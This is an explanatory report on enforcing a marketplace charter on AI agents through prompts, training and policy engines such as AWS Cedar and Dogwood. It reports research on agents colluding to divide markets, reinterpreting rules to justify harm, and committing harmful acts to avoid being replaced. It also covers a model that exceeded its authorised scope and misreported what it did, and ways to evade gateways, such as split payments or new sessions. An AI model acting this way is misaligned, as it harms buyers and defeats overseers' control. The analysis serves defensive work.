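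The obedient agents charged about $1.04 for something that cost $1.00 to make, giving up nearly all their profit, which no principal would want. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to put such an instruction in their prompts.

The same kind of instruction can backfire with a weaker model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that telling a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. Profits fell because the agents priced badly, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. Similar instructions steered the larger GPT-5.4 away from collusion more effectively, so part of the problem may disappear as models improve.

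Cahyono's results are a reason not to rely on that. His three models are newer than those in the Cournot experiment, and all of them understood the rule about complete logs. Without the reward, 15 pairs of each model played ten episodes and never broke the rule together. With it, pairs of all three models did. *PROVE* (2026) links this pattern to the notes that agents write to themselves. After losing the reward to a rejection, agents conclude that the rule should be relaxed and act on that conclusion in later episodes. A charter in the prompt can thus stop binding agents even when its text stays in place and nobody interferes with it.

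The rule in these tests was unusual because the agents could not finish the task properly without breaking it. After Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, they accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Some breaches of a charter may therefore have a simpler remedy than fines. If agents in the marketplace keep paying more than $500 without approval because nobody answers their requests at night, the operator could require dealers to keep someone on call.

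The profit motive for dividing a market is harder to remove. More competitors would help. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The Cournot experiment had only two firms, which is close to the worst case for a charter. Its figures may therefore overstate how often agents would collude in a busy marketplace, though they may be about right for a small town with two dealers.

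## Training a charter into the model

A charter in the prompt is easy to delete, and agents may break it when following it would cost their principals money. Training builds the rules into the model's weights instead. Large developers already do this with their own rules. OpenAI trains its models towards its Model Spec, a public document describing how they should behave, and Anthropic trains Claude towards a similar document called a constitution. For a marketplace charter, every developer would have to train on the same text, and the operator would need a way to tell whether they had.

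### How text becomes a tendency

In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. The resulting model can continue any document but has no settled way of acting as an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires, and the model becomes more likely to answer that way.

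A developer could train the kitchen-equipment marketplace's payment rule into a model by putting the charter in the model's prompt, collecting its answers to thousands of payment requests, and discarding those that break the rule. It would then fine-tune the model on the remaining answers without the charter in the prompt, so that the model learns to ask for approval above $500 without seeing the rule. This method is called context distillation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used it to teach a short constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The paper also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them against the constitution, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

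Training examples can't cover every case. If every example concerns a single invoice, the model may learn the general rule, or it may learn only to ask about large invoices and then pay an $800 bill in two parts of $400 without asking. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, the example answers include reasoning about what the written rules require, so the model learns to apply the rules as well as imitate the answers.

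Model spec midtraining instead adds a stage before training on examples. The developer trains the model on a large collection of machine-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, using the same method as for ordinary text. For the marketplace, these might include an invented trade-press article on why agents need approval for large payments.

### The same examples with different reasons

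*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed with a toy experiment how such documents change what a model learns. The researchers wrote two specs with the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec. Then they fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

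The copy with the affordability spec then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, although none of these subjects appeared in the cheese conversations. The copy with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed weaker effects. The model seems to have learned from the documents how to interpret the conversations, and from the conversations to act on that interpretation.

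Two developers who adopt the same charter could train on identical examples of compliance and still produce agents that act differently in a new situation. If one model has learned that large payments need approval to prevent fraud, it may pay a trusted supplier without asking. If the other has learned that they need approval because the owner wants control over spending, it will probably ask. The developers would therefore need to share the reasons for the rules as well as the examples.

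### An agent that may be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, an agent handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. To comply, the agent has to accept being replaced.

The spec for this experiment explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a short exchange of one question and one answer, very unlike the long email task, so the test measured whether the training carried over to a new kind of situation.

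As a baseline, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that included reasoning about the spec. They took this method from the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment and left out the full method's reinforcement learning. The table gives the average rate of harmful acts for two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None on this spec | 68% | 54% |
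| Examples with reasoning (baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The reduction is large, and for Qwen2.5-32B it is much larger than the baseline's. Training on spec documents and then on examples without reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. Leaving out the reasoning could help oversight, because developers monitor what a model writes before it acts, and a model trained directly on approved reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it is about to do.

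The advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows, though. When Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000, the combined method did better than examples alone at every size. But on Qwen3-32B, examples alone eventually caught up. By then both methods were close to zero harmful acts, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. These comparisons also rest on one training run per setting.

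A developer with plenty of data and computing power may therefore gain little from the documents. They would be more useful to a developer who has agreed to train on someone else's charter and wants to do it with little data and computing power. On Qwen2.5-32B, the documents gave comparable results with about a fortieth of the examples, and on Qwen3-32B with about a tenth of the examples with reasoning.

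### Bare rules and explained rules

Drafters of a charter have to decide how much to explain. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many detailed subrules, matching the second in length. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful acts compared with the rules alone.

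They differed more in their effect on "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules. Subrules lowered the rate to 12% and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6% with bare rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations. A charter that bans sellers from dividing a market might therefore do better to explain that the practice raises prices for buyers than to list twenty ways of doing it.

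Khursheed and colleagues found much less benefit from reasons. They trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that shared five rules but justified them differently. The constitutions either gave no reason for the rules, said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, or derived them from the interests of the United States. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule, and the models learned to break it whichever constitution they had trained on.

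The two results may be compatible because the reasons given to the models were so different. In the constitution based on American interests, the reason to avoid harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which hardly helps a model decide what counts as harm. Another difference is that Li and colleagues did not reward their models for breaking the rules. Good reasons may help a model interpret a rule in an unfamiliar case without protecting the rule from later training that rewards the model for ignoring it.

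### OpenAI's experiment with fictional AIs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the main reason to doubt that training on documents works at scale. The study began from the worry that models pick up bad behaviour from stories about AI systems that misbehave. Earlier work by Tice and colleagues had found that documents about badly behaved AI made models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AI might help. OpenAI tried the same approach on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025.

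Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents, including film plots, news features and textbook chapters, in which an AI system chose the right action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the system chose the wrong action, and gave a third copy none of these documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

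On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In tests that used conversations, including one of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made no consistent difference, and on one benchmark the copy trained on descriptions of bad behaviour did better. When the researchers tested the models as agents, for instance on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly. The effects therefore faded as the tests became less like the documents, and those of the bad examples also tended to disappear after the reasoning training.

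This does not directly refute Li and colleagues. OpenAI's documents were stories about particular situations and did not explain a spec. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its models never saw examples of the behaviour it wanted. In Li and colleagues' experiment, documents without examples also fell well short, and the large reduction came from combining the two. OpenAI's researchers list knowledge of a model's spec among the options they have yet to try.

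OpenAI's result is still a reason for caution about using the method on a frontier model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may not carry over to models with much heavier reasoning training, which is the kind OpenAI applied after training on the documents. A marketplace also needs the charter to hold when the model acts as an agent, and OpenAI found no effect in that setting.

### A trained charter against profit

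*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the marketplace's problem. A model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. A seven-clause charter determines which crew should get the job, and that crew often costs more than the cheapest, on average about one and a half times as much. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open-weight model, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.

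They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples alone couldn't determine which motive it learned. The documents had taught the model to favor the charter, which it followed 90% of the time in later cases where the two conflicted.

In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and compliance fell to 13%. The model also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as the cost of doing so rose. Contrary examples also weakened training that favored profit. When Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, including 2% contrary examples cut its rate of profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

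The model that now mostly ignored the charter and the model that obeyed it both knew the clauses, and they said at similar rates that they preferred following rules to making a profit. An operator who interviewed the two agents before admitting them to a marketplace could not have told which one would comply.

Clauses without examples were another weak point. In a different experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its clauses. On the two remaining clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller still when the documents only described the two clauses and never showed a model following them. If an operator amended its charter, the developers would have to produce new examples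 for the amendment, because the text alone would not be enough.

Baines and colleagues also trained a Google model with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning examples. The charter documents then had much less influence, and models that did not write out their reasoning mostly chose profit. Models that did write it out sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

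The researchers caution that their methods follow what is publicly known about midtraining and may differ from what leading companies do. The setting is also artificial, and the contrary examples came from the same task they used to test the model. A trained charter might be less affected by a few contrary examples from an unrelated task.

### How long trained rules last

Later training can weaken a rule a model has learned, even if that training is unrelated to the rule. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to consider animal welfare. A copy trained on documents scored 77% on their test, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, both scored about 52%. The experiment used one small model and little training of either kind.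 Tice and colleagues found that such effects survived later fine-tuning, perhaps because they introduced their documents earlier, before the model had learned to act as an assistant.

A trained constitution holds up less well against training that rewards breaking its rules. Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning of this kind in two settings. Afterward, models with a trained constitution broke its rules about as readily as a model without one, although in one of the settings they took longer to learn to. Continuing to reward the constitution at the same time slowed the change in one setting and made no difference in the other. Some of the constitution training did survive, since the models still cheated less than the original model on tasks unlike the ones where cheating had been rewarded.

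Training on the constitution also changed how the models justified their harmful answers. In one setting, they gave 92% of these answers after arguing that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model that had never trained on a constitution. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore their earlier behaviour, so an operator can't count on repairing a trained charter by adding it to the prompt.

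Khursheed and colleagues also cite more encouraging studies. In one, the effects of training against covert rule-breaking weakened only slightly when the developer later trained the model's capabilities. In another, the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through further training to avoid harm, though that further training pushed the model in the same direction as the constitution. The evidence so far suggests that a trained rule lasts best when later training supports it or at least does not reward breaking it.

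This leaves a charter poorly protected in open-weight models. The rival dealer in the marketplace holds the weights and can retrain them whenever it likes. It could even remove the charter by accident. For example, the dealer might fine-tune its agent on ten years of the shop's sales records to teach it the business. If the records include a few deals in which staff put profit ahead of a charter rule, those deals could have the same effect as the 2% of contrary examples in the shipping experiment. The dealer and the operator might not notice, since the agent could still describe the charter correctly.

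A closed model is better protected from the dealer, who can change its weights only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. But the developer can change them at any time, and normally does so with every new version.

### Getting developers to train on one text

Copyright is not the main obstacle to a shared text. OpenAI announced in *sharing the latest model spec* that it was releasing the spec into the public domain under Creative Commons' CC0 licence, which lets anyone use, adapt and build on it. A rival could train on the spec without asking permission, and an operator could copy parts of it into a charter.

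Training can move one developer's model towards values in another developer's charter. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. Two were Olmo models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and two were Qwen models from Alibaba. The training consistently moved each model towards the value in question.

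But training on one value also changed how well the models followed others. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these side effects. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect. Measurements of the model's internal activity were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best methods, but still left a lot unexplained. A developer asked to train on a marketplace's charter therefore can't tell from reading it what else will change in a model that millions of people use for other purposes. It would have to retest the whole model, and might reasonably refuse the request.

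The developers' own specs could also conflict with the charter, and each company would have to decide which takes precedence. Training therefore seems better suited to a few general rules that many marketplaces share, such as requiring agents to identify themselves as agents, than to one marketplace's $500 limit.

### What outsiders can test

If a developer did agree, the operator would want evidence that the developer had kept the agreement. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from observing what a model does, from process evidence, which concerns how the developer trained and checked it. Outsiders can gather behavioural evidence by questioning the model, but they largely depend on the developer to disclose process evidence. GovAI finds significant gaps in both kinds of evidence.

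*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of more than 100 statements in these documents, GPT-4.1 wrote questions to test whether a model complied. Each model answered the questions, and other models judged the answers.

Anthropic's models complied with their company's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, as judged by each company's own models. Google's score is hard to compare with the others because its document was a set of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. The researchers chose questions that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures do not estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use.

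The results across companies are more relevant to a shared charter. Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did, although they did badly on some statements. For example, the spec calls for refusals of about a sentence with no preaching, but Claude's were often long and could sound judgemental. The specs overlap a good deal, so models trained on one document will meet many of another's requirements. This helps an operator who wants similar behaviour from different developers' agents, but it also means that a high score doesn't prove that a developer trained its model on the charter.

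A low score may reflect a flaw in the charter or the judge rather than in the model. One statement in OpenAI's spec required models to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though an emergency would call for it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve frontier models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as common, and many of these cases exposed contradictions or vague wording. An operator could use a similar test to find such defects in a draft charter before asking anyone to train on it.

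Newer models comply better, at least by their developers' own measurements. OpenAI reports that compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, though the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Developers can also test one another's models. When OpenAI tested how models handle user requests that conflict with their standing instructions, Anthropic's Claude 4 models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3. Such tests are more credible than a company's report on itself because a rival has a motive to look hard for failures. But they would cover only the version the rival examined, and a dealer could have retrained its copy since.

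### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex because the model did not reliably stay within its limits. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done.

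OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). The model had improved at finishing its work instead of giving up early. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*). OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within scope.

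The marketplace's payment rule requires the behaviour that this model lacked. An agent with a $700 invoice has to stop and request approval, even though paying at once would finish the task sooner. OpenAI wrote the spec and controlled the weights and training data, yet its new model was worse in this respect than the one before. A developer with the same control over its own model could not honestly guarantee that its next version would follow an outside party's charter.

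The decision also shows that internal tests can catch such a failure before release. Keeping the failure from customers depended on OpenAI's willingness to give up a planned product. Under a shared charter, every developer would have to test each new version and hold back any that failed, even if the developer was losing customers to a rival's agent.

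## A policy engine between the agent and its tools

OpenAI's training did not reliably keep its own new model within its permitted scope, so a marketplace operator has reason to want a check that does not depend on what the model has learned. A policy engine is such a check, because it sits between the model and its tools and can block a call without changing the model or its prompt.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a policy engine as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. The engine left its trial phase on 3 March 2026, when it was available in thirteen AWS regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for stating who may do what. They can now also use Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an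 agent's earlier actions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

AWS put the check outside the model because prompt injection can get past both the prompt and the training, according to its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Checks written into each tool's code hold up better but are hard to audit when scattered across many tools. AWS also warns against relying mainly on human approval, because people tire of approving too many actions.

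### One payment from proposal to log

Suppose the API agent in the kitchen-equipment marketplace has to pay a $300 freight bill. The model generates a call to a tool named make_payment, with the invoice number and the amount filled in. The agent's software sends the call to a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The call includes an identity token, a signed statement of who is calling and in what role.

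The gateway holds the call and requests a decision from the engine. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the engine bases its decision on the caller's identity, the tool and the tool's input parameters. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment service. Otherwise the payment service never receives it. AWS's monitoring service logs the decision in both cases.

The identity comes from the token, which the model can't alter, while the model writes the amount and the invoice number. A rule can therefore rely on the token to establish that the caller is a registered dealer, but not on unverified parameters that the model wrote.

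The engine refuses any call that no rule permits. If the dealer connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use it, which is safer than letting the agent use it without limits. If the rules would refuse every possible call to a tool, the gateway also hides it from the model by leaving it off the list of tools it gives the agent.

Rules come in two kinds, permit and forbid. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining them:

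1. If any forbid rule matches the call, the engine refuses it.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the engine allows it.
3. If no rule matches, the engine refuses it.

The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* points out that forbid rules are useful even when the engine refuses everything by default, because they still hold if somebody later adds a permit rule that is too broad. The operator could therefore write the charter's prohibitions once and let each dealer add permissions for its own agent, and no permission could override them.

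The same precedence can block too much. In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule lets gold customers have refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Gold customers then get no refunds under the permit rule. Adding more permissions won't help, so somebody has to find the forbid rule and correct it.

### The payment rule as code

Plain Cedar can enforce the payment rule's $500 limit but not the human approval required above it, because it evaluates each call separately and has no record of earlier events. A programmer could add an "approved" field to the payment tool, but the model would fill it in and could write "true" without approval in order to finish its task.

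In Dogwood, the engine can look for the approval in its own record of the session. The rule needs a second tool, here named ask_owner, which sends the invoice number and the amount to a person and returns the answer:

```
permit ( principal,
         action == AgentCore::Action::"make_payment",
         resource );

forbid ( principal,
         action == AgentCore::Action::"make_payment",
         resource )
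when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"ask_owner"::response{
      input.invoice:   context.input.invoice,
      input.amount:    context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The engine allows the $300 freight bill because the permit rule matches and the forbid rule doesn't. If the agent tries to buy a $700 oven without asking, both rules match and the engine refuses the payment. Once a person has approved that invoice for that amount, the "unless" part lifts the prohibition for an hour, and the same call goes through. A complete set of rules would also need one that permits calls to ask_owner.

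AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a very similar rule for refunds, which ties each approval to a particular charge so that the agent can't use it for another. The payment rule here also compares the amount. Without that line, an agent with approval for a $700 invoice could pay $7,000 on it. The 500 in the rule is in whatever unit the payment tool uses, so if the tool counts in cents, the rule stops every payment above $5.

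The engine also cannot detect whether the person who clicked "approve" read the request. If an owner approves all fifty requests they get each day without reading them, the agent complies with the code, but the rule no longer protects anyone.

### Split bills and new sessions

An agent can still pay a $700 invoice in two parts of $350, because each part is below the limit. Dogwood can prevent this with running totals. AWS's example for a bank refuses any transfer that would bring the total for the past 12 hours above $50,000, and a marketplace could total the payments on each invoice in the same way.

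A cap on a running total can fail when an agent sends several requests at once, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each one, so all three pass. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and the engine then refuses the third transfer.

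Counting requests is safer against an agent that acts in parallel, but the count includes requests that the engine refused. Under the bank's rule, one mistaken request for $60,000 would use up the allowance, and the engine would refuse every transfer in that session for the next 12 hours.

The larger weakness is that the engine considers only the history of the current session, and no further back than 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The caller supplies the session ID, and a new session starts with an empty history, so an agent that opened a new session for the second $350 would get past the running total. AWS acknowledges this limit in its security notes. An operator could narrow the gap by having the payment service keep a total for each invoice, but then the rule would depend on that service as well as the engine.

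Amendments take effect more reliably in a policy engine than in AGENTS.md, which Codex reads only once per run. When a history-based rule changes in AgentCore, the engine ends all open sessions. Agents then have to start again under the new rules, and they lose any approvals they had obtained.

### Why the ban on dividing markets resists this treatment

The engine has little to check when enforcing the ban on dividing markets, because agents divide a market largely by not bidding. If the API agent leaves restaurants to its rival, it makes no calls offering them espresso machines for the engine to examine, and its offers to households are proper.

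Even if the engine could detect the omission, it couldn't correct it, because it can only allow or refuse a call and can't make an agent bid. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to support Dogwood rules that require something to happen eventually, but a rule requiring every dealer to eventually bid for every customer would be absurd.

History doesn't help much either, because the pattern takes weeks to show and the engine keeps at most a day of history from one session. AWS lists a much simpler rule, a limit of ten transfers a day for one customer across all sessions, as unenforceable. The ban on dividing markets would require counting across sellers as well as sessions.

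An operator could try to block the agreement instead of the pattern. AgentCore rules can use a separate content checker that scores free text, for example on how likely it is to contain a Social Security number. If the operator had a checker for offers to divide up customers, the engine could refuse messages with a high score. This might stop a cartel that negotiates openly, but the agents in the Cournot experiment specialised in different goods even though they could not send each other messages.

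The engine could help enforce a penalty after someone else has detected the pattern. The identity token can carry facts about the caller, so the operator could record a dealer's suspension there, and one forbid rule could then block that dealer's sales. A detector would judge the dealers, as in the experiment with fines, and the engine would make the penalty hard to escape.

The disclosure rule falls between these two cases. The engine can't add a disclosure to a message, but it can block a first message that lacks a fixed sentence such as "I am an automated agent". This works if agents contact customers through a messaging tool behind the gateway. It wouldn't prevent an agent from denying in its next message that it is automated.

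### Translating a charter into code

Few people who draft charters can write Cedar, so AgentCore includes a translator that turns ordinary English into rules. A language model splits the text into single requirements, sets aside those the engine can't enforce, and writes a rule for each of the others. Conventional software checks that every rule is valid code and refers only to tools and parameters that exist. When a rule fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

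For rules in plain Cedar, AWS adds a check that converts each rule into a mathematical formula and can prove that the rule has an effect its author probably did not want. In one of AWS's examples, the author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier and can never permit anything. Another rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

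The same analysis can compare two versions of a rule, which would help when an operator amends a charter. In a third example, a discount doesn't apply to limited editions, and an editor adds a condition so that the exclusion covers only orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, although the longer text looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, which the old rule blocked.

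InfoQ reports that a set of rules can no longer go through the formal analysis if any of them refers to past actions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The payment rule depends on a record of approval, so an operator who wants to enforce it in full has to accept weaker checking of the code. Evaluation can also slow down as the record of events grows, whereas Cedar has no loops and normally decides quickly.

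None of these checks can establish that a valid rule matches the charter's meaning. AWS says that checking with formal analysis "significantly improves" the accuracy of its Cedar translations but gives no error rate, and it advises customers to compare each rule with the sentence it came from. The two differ on one page of AWS's own documentation, where the text describes a refund limit of "$500 or less" but the code requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail.

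Ordinary legal drafting leaves many such choices open. "No more than three refunds an hour" might refer to each customer or each agent, and might or might not include refused attempts. "Recently" and "reasonable" cannot be translated into code at all. If the two dealers each translated the charter, they could produce different rules and both believe they had followed the text. The operator could avoid this by publishing the code along with the charter and stating which prevails if they conflict.

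The translator also works best on a bare list of rules. AWS recommends removing background and reasons before submitting a document. Li and colleagues found that explanations helped models apply a trained rule properly, so a charter may need one version with reasons for training models and another without them for the policy engine.

Some requirements should stay out of the engine. AWS gives the example of requiring agents to act in the customer's best financial interest. This requirement specifies no action or testable condition, and AWS assigns it to the agent's instructions, training and evaluations.

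### A checkpoint for a whole building

A Cedar rule compares a call with fixed conditions and doesn't predict the call's effects. Ghoroghi proposes a more ambitious checkpoint for office buildings, where agents from different suppliers may control the same cooling plant. A computer model of the building, updated with sensor readings, would test every command before it reached the equipment. The proposal's highest rule is that no command reaches the equipment without going through the model, so the check would apply to every agent, no matter who made it.

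Ghoroghi gives an example set on a summer afternoon. At 13:20 the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building for using 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00, and needs an answer within 60 seconds. The building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kilowatts, which would earn more, by letting the cooling water run three degrees warmer. The tenants' agent agrees to raise the temperature limit temporarily from the normal 26°C to 27°C.

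The building model predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The checkpoint has to use the worst case, 28.5°C, which exceeds an absolute ceiling of 28°C. The agents can't waive this ceiling by agreement because it protects people outside the agreement. The checkpoint therefore refuses the command and gives the reason. The operator's agent then proposes a smaller change with some cooling in advance, which would save 120 kilowatts. The worst case is now 27.9°C, and the checkpoint accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

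A fixed limit on the cooling water's temperature would not have given the same result, since a rise of three degrees might be harmless on a mild day. The checkpoint evaluates the effect on the people in the building. A marketplace would need a comparable check to determine whether a dealer's next sale contributes to a market division, but nobody can predict the behavior of buyers and competitors as well as engineers can predict room temperature.

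Even in a building, Ghoroghi's proposal would block an action only if its harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate, and is quick to check. The carbon emissions from one afternoon are small and hard to forecast, so the proposal leaves them to a later audit against meter readings, with penalties for agents that keep exceeding their allowance.

Ghoroghi has not built the checkpoint, and the figures are illustrative. He notes that such models are commonly off by more than one degree over four hours. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the revised plan's worst case would be 28.4°C, and the checkpoint would refuse that plan too. A wide margin therefore blocks useful plans, while one that is too narrow lets harmful plans through. Ghoroghi proposes an appeal to human adjudicators, with compensation when the model was at fault. It is an open question whether a district with thousands of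 such decisions at once could run this way.

Ghoroghi distinguishes the proposal from existing policy engines for language-model agents, such as AgentSpec by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. Those engines keep one agent's actions within declared limits. His checkpoint is meant to serve parties whose interests conflict, so it must also specify who may amend its rules and how to contest a decision. A marketplace with rival dealers needs the same provisions.

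### Whose gateway the agents pass through

AWS's engine checks only the calls that go through its gateway. If the dealer's agent can also open a web browser and pay with a saved card, the engine can't enforce the $500 rule on that payment. In 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their intended boundary, so an operator can't assume that agents will use only the gateway.

Closing the other routes takes separate work. AWS documents how to make a gateway the only way to reach an agent that runs on its service. Payments need a similar restriction on access to the payment service, which must accept instructions only from the gateway. The agent must also never hold the card number or password.

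A separate problem is that if each dealer runs its own gateway, each can delete the payment rule from its own engine or switch the rule to a trial mode called LOG_ONLY. According to AWS, the engine in this mode evaluates every call and logs the result but does not block any call because of that rule. The mode is meant for testing a rule before relying on it, but a dealer could leave it on indefinitely.

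The marketplace's operator could instead put a single gateway in front of the marketplace's tools for listing, ordering and paying. This is the closest a policy engine comes to binding agents from different developers, because the API agent, the open-weights agent and the consumer agent would all face the same rules, and none of their makers could alter them. AWS says that enforcement works regardless of how the agent was built.

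It covers only what happens inside the marketplace, though. The household's purchase of an oven goes through the operator's gateway, but a dealer's payment to a freight company or a repair engineer probably doesn't. For those payments the operator depends on the dealers' own policy engines. AgentCore can't combine the histories either, because its sessions don't extend across different customers' AWS accounts.

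Human approval is also hard to verify in a shared gateway. The operator's engine has to check whether a person at the dealership approved a $700 payment. If it relies on the dealer's own software for this, the dealer can program that software to report approval every time. The operator would do better to send the approval request directly to a registered person.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that combines rules from several parties. Kaul and Lan work for eBay, which runs its own marketplace. AgentBound checks three sources before each action: the permissions the owner has delegated, the owner's signed rules of conduct, and a statement from the site about what the action does there, such as whether it is reversible. Each source can lead to permission, review or refusal, and the strictest result applies. A human can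 approve an action that needs review, but can't override a refusal.

The site's statement describes actions and is not a charter, but an operator could add charter rules as another source on the same principle. The dealer's rules could then make the agent stricter than the charter requires, but not more lenient.

However, AgentBound has the same limits as AWS's gateway. Kaul and colleagues assume that the agent's environment passes every consequential action to the checkpoint before carrying it out, and that nobody has stolen the keys that sign the rules. The operator can't rely on the first assumption in the case of the rival dealer, who runs downloaded weights on the dealership's own computers. The dealer would have to prove that the engine ran and that it used the right rules.

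Dealers in turn have to trust the shared gateway's operator, who can lower the payment limit overnight or exempt a favoured seller. A published hash of the rules wouldn't show that the engine was using them. Ghoroghi would require notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature before anyone changed the most important rules. He would also keep the rules under version control so that nobody could alter them silently. These safeguards would protect dealers only if someone other than the operator had access to the engine and its logs.

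## Proving to another party that a guardrail ran

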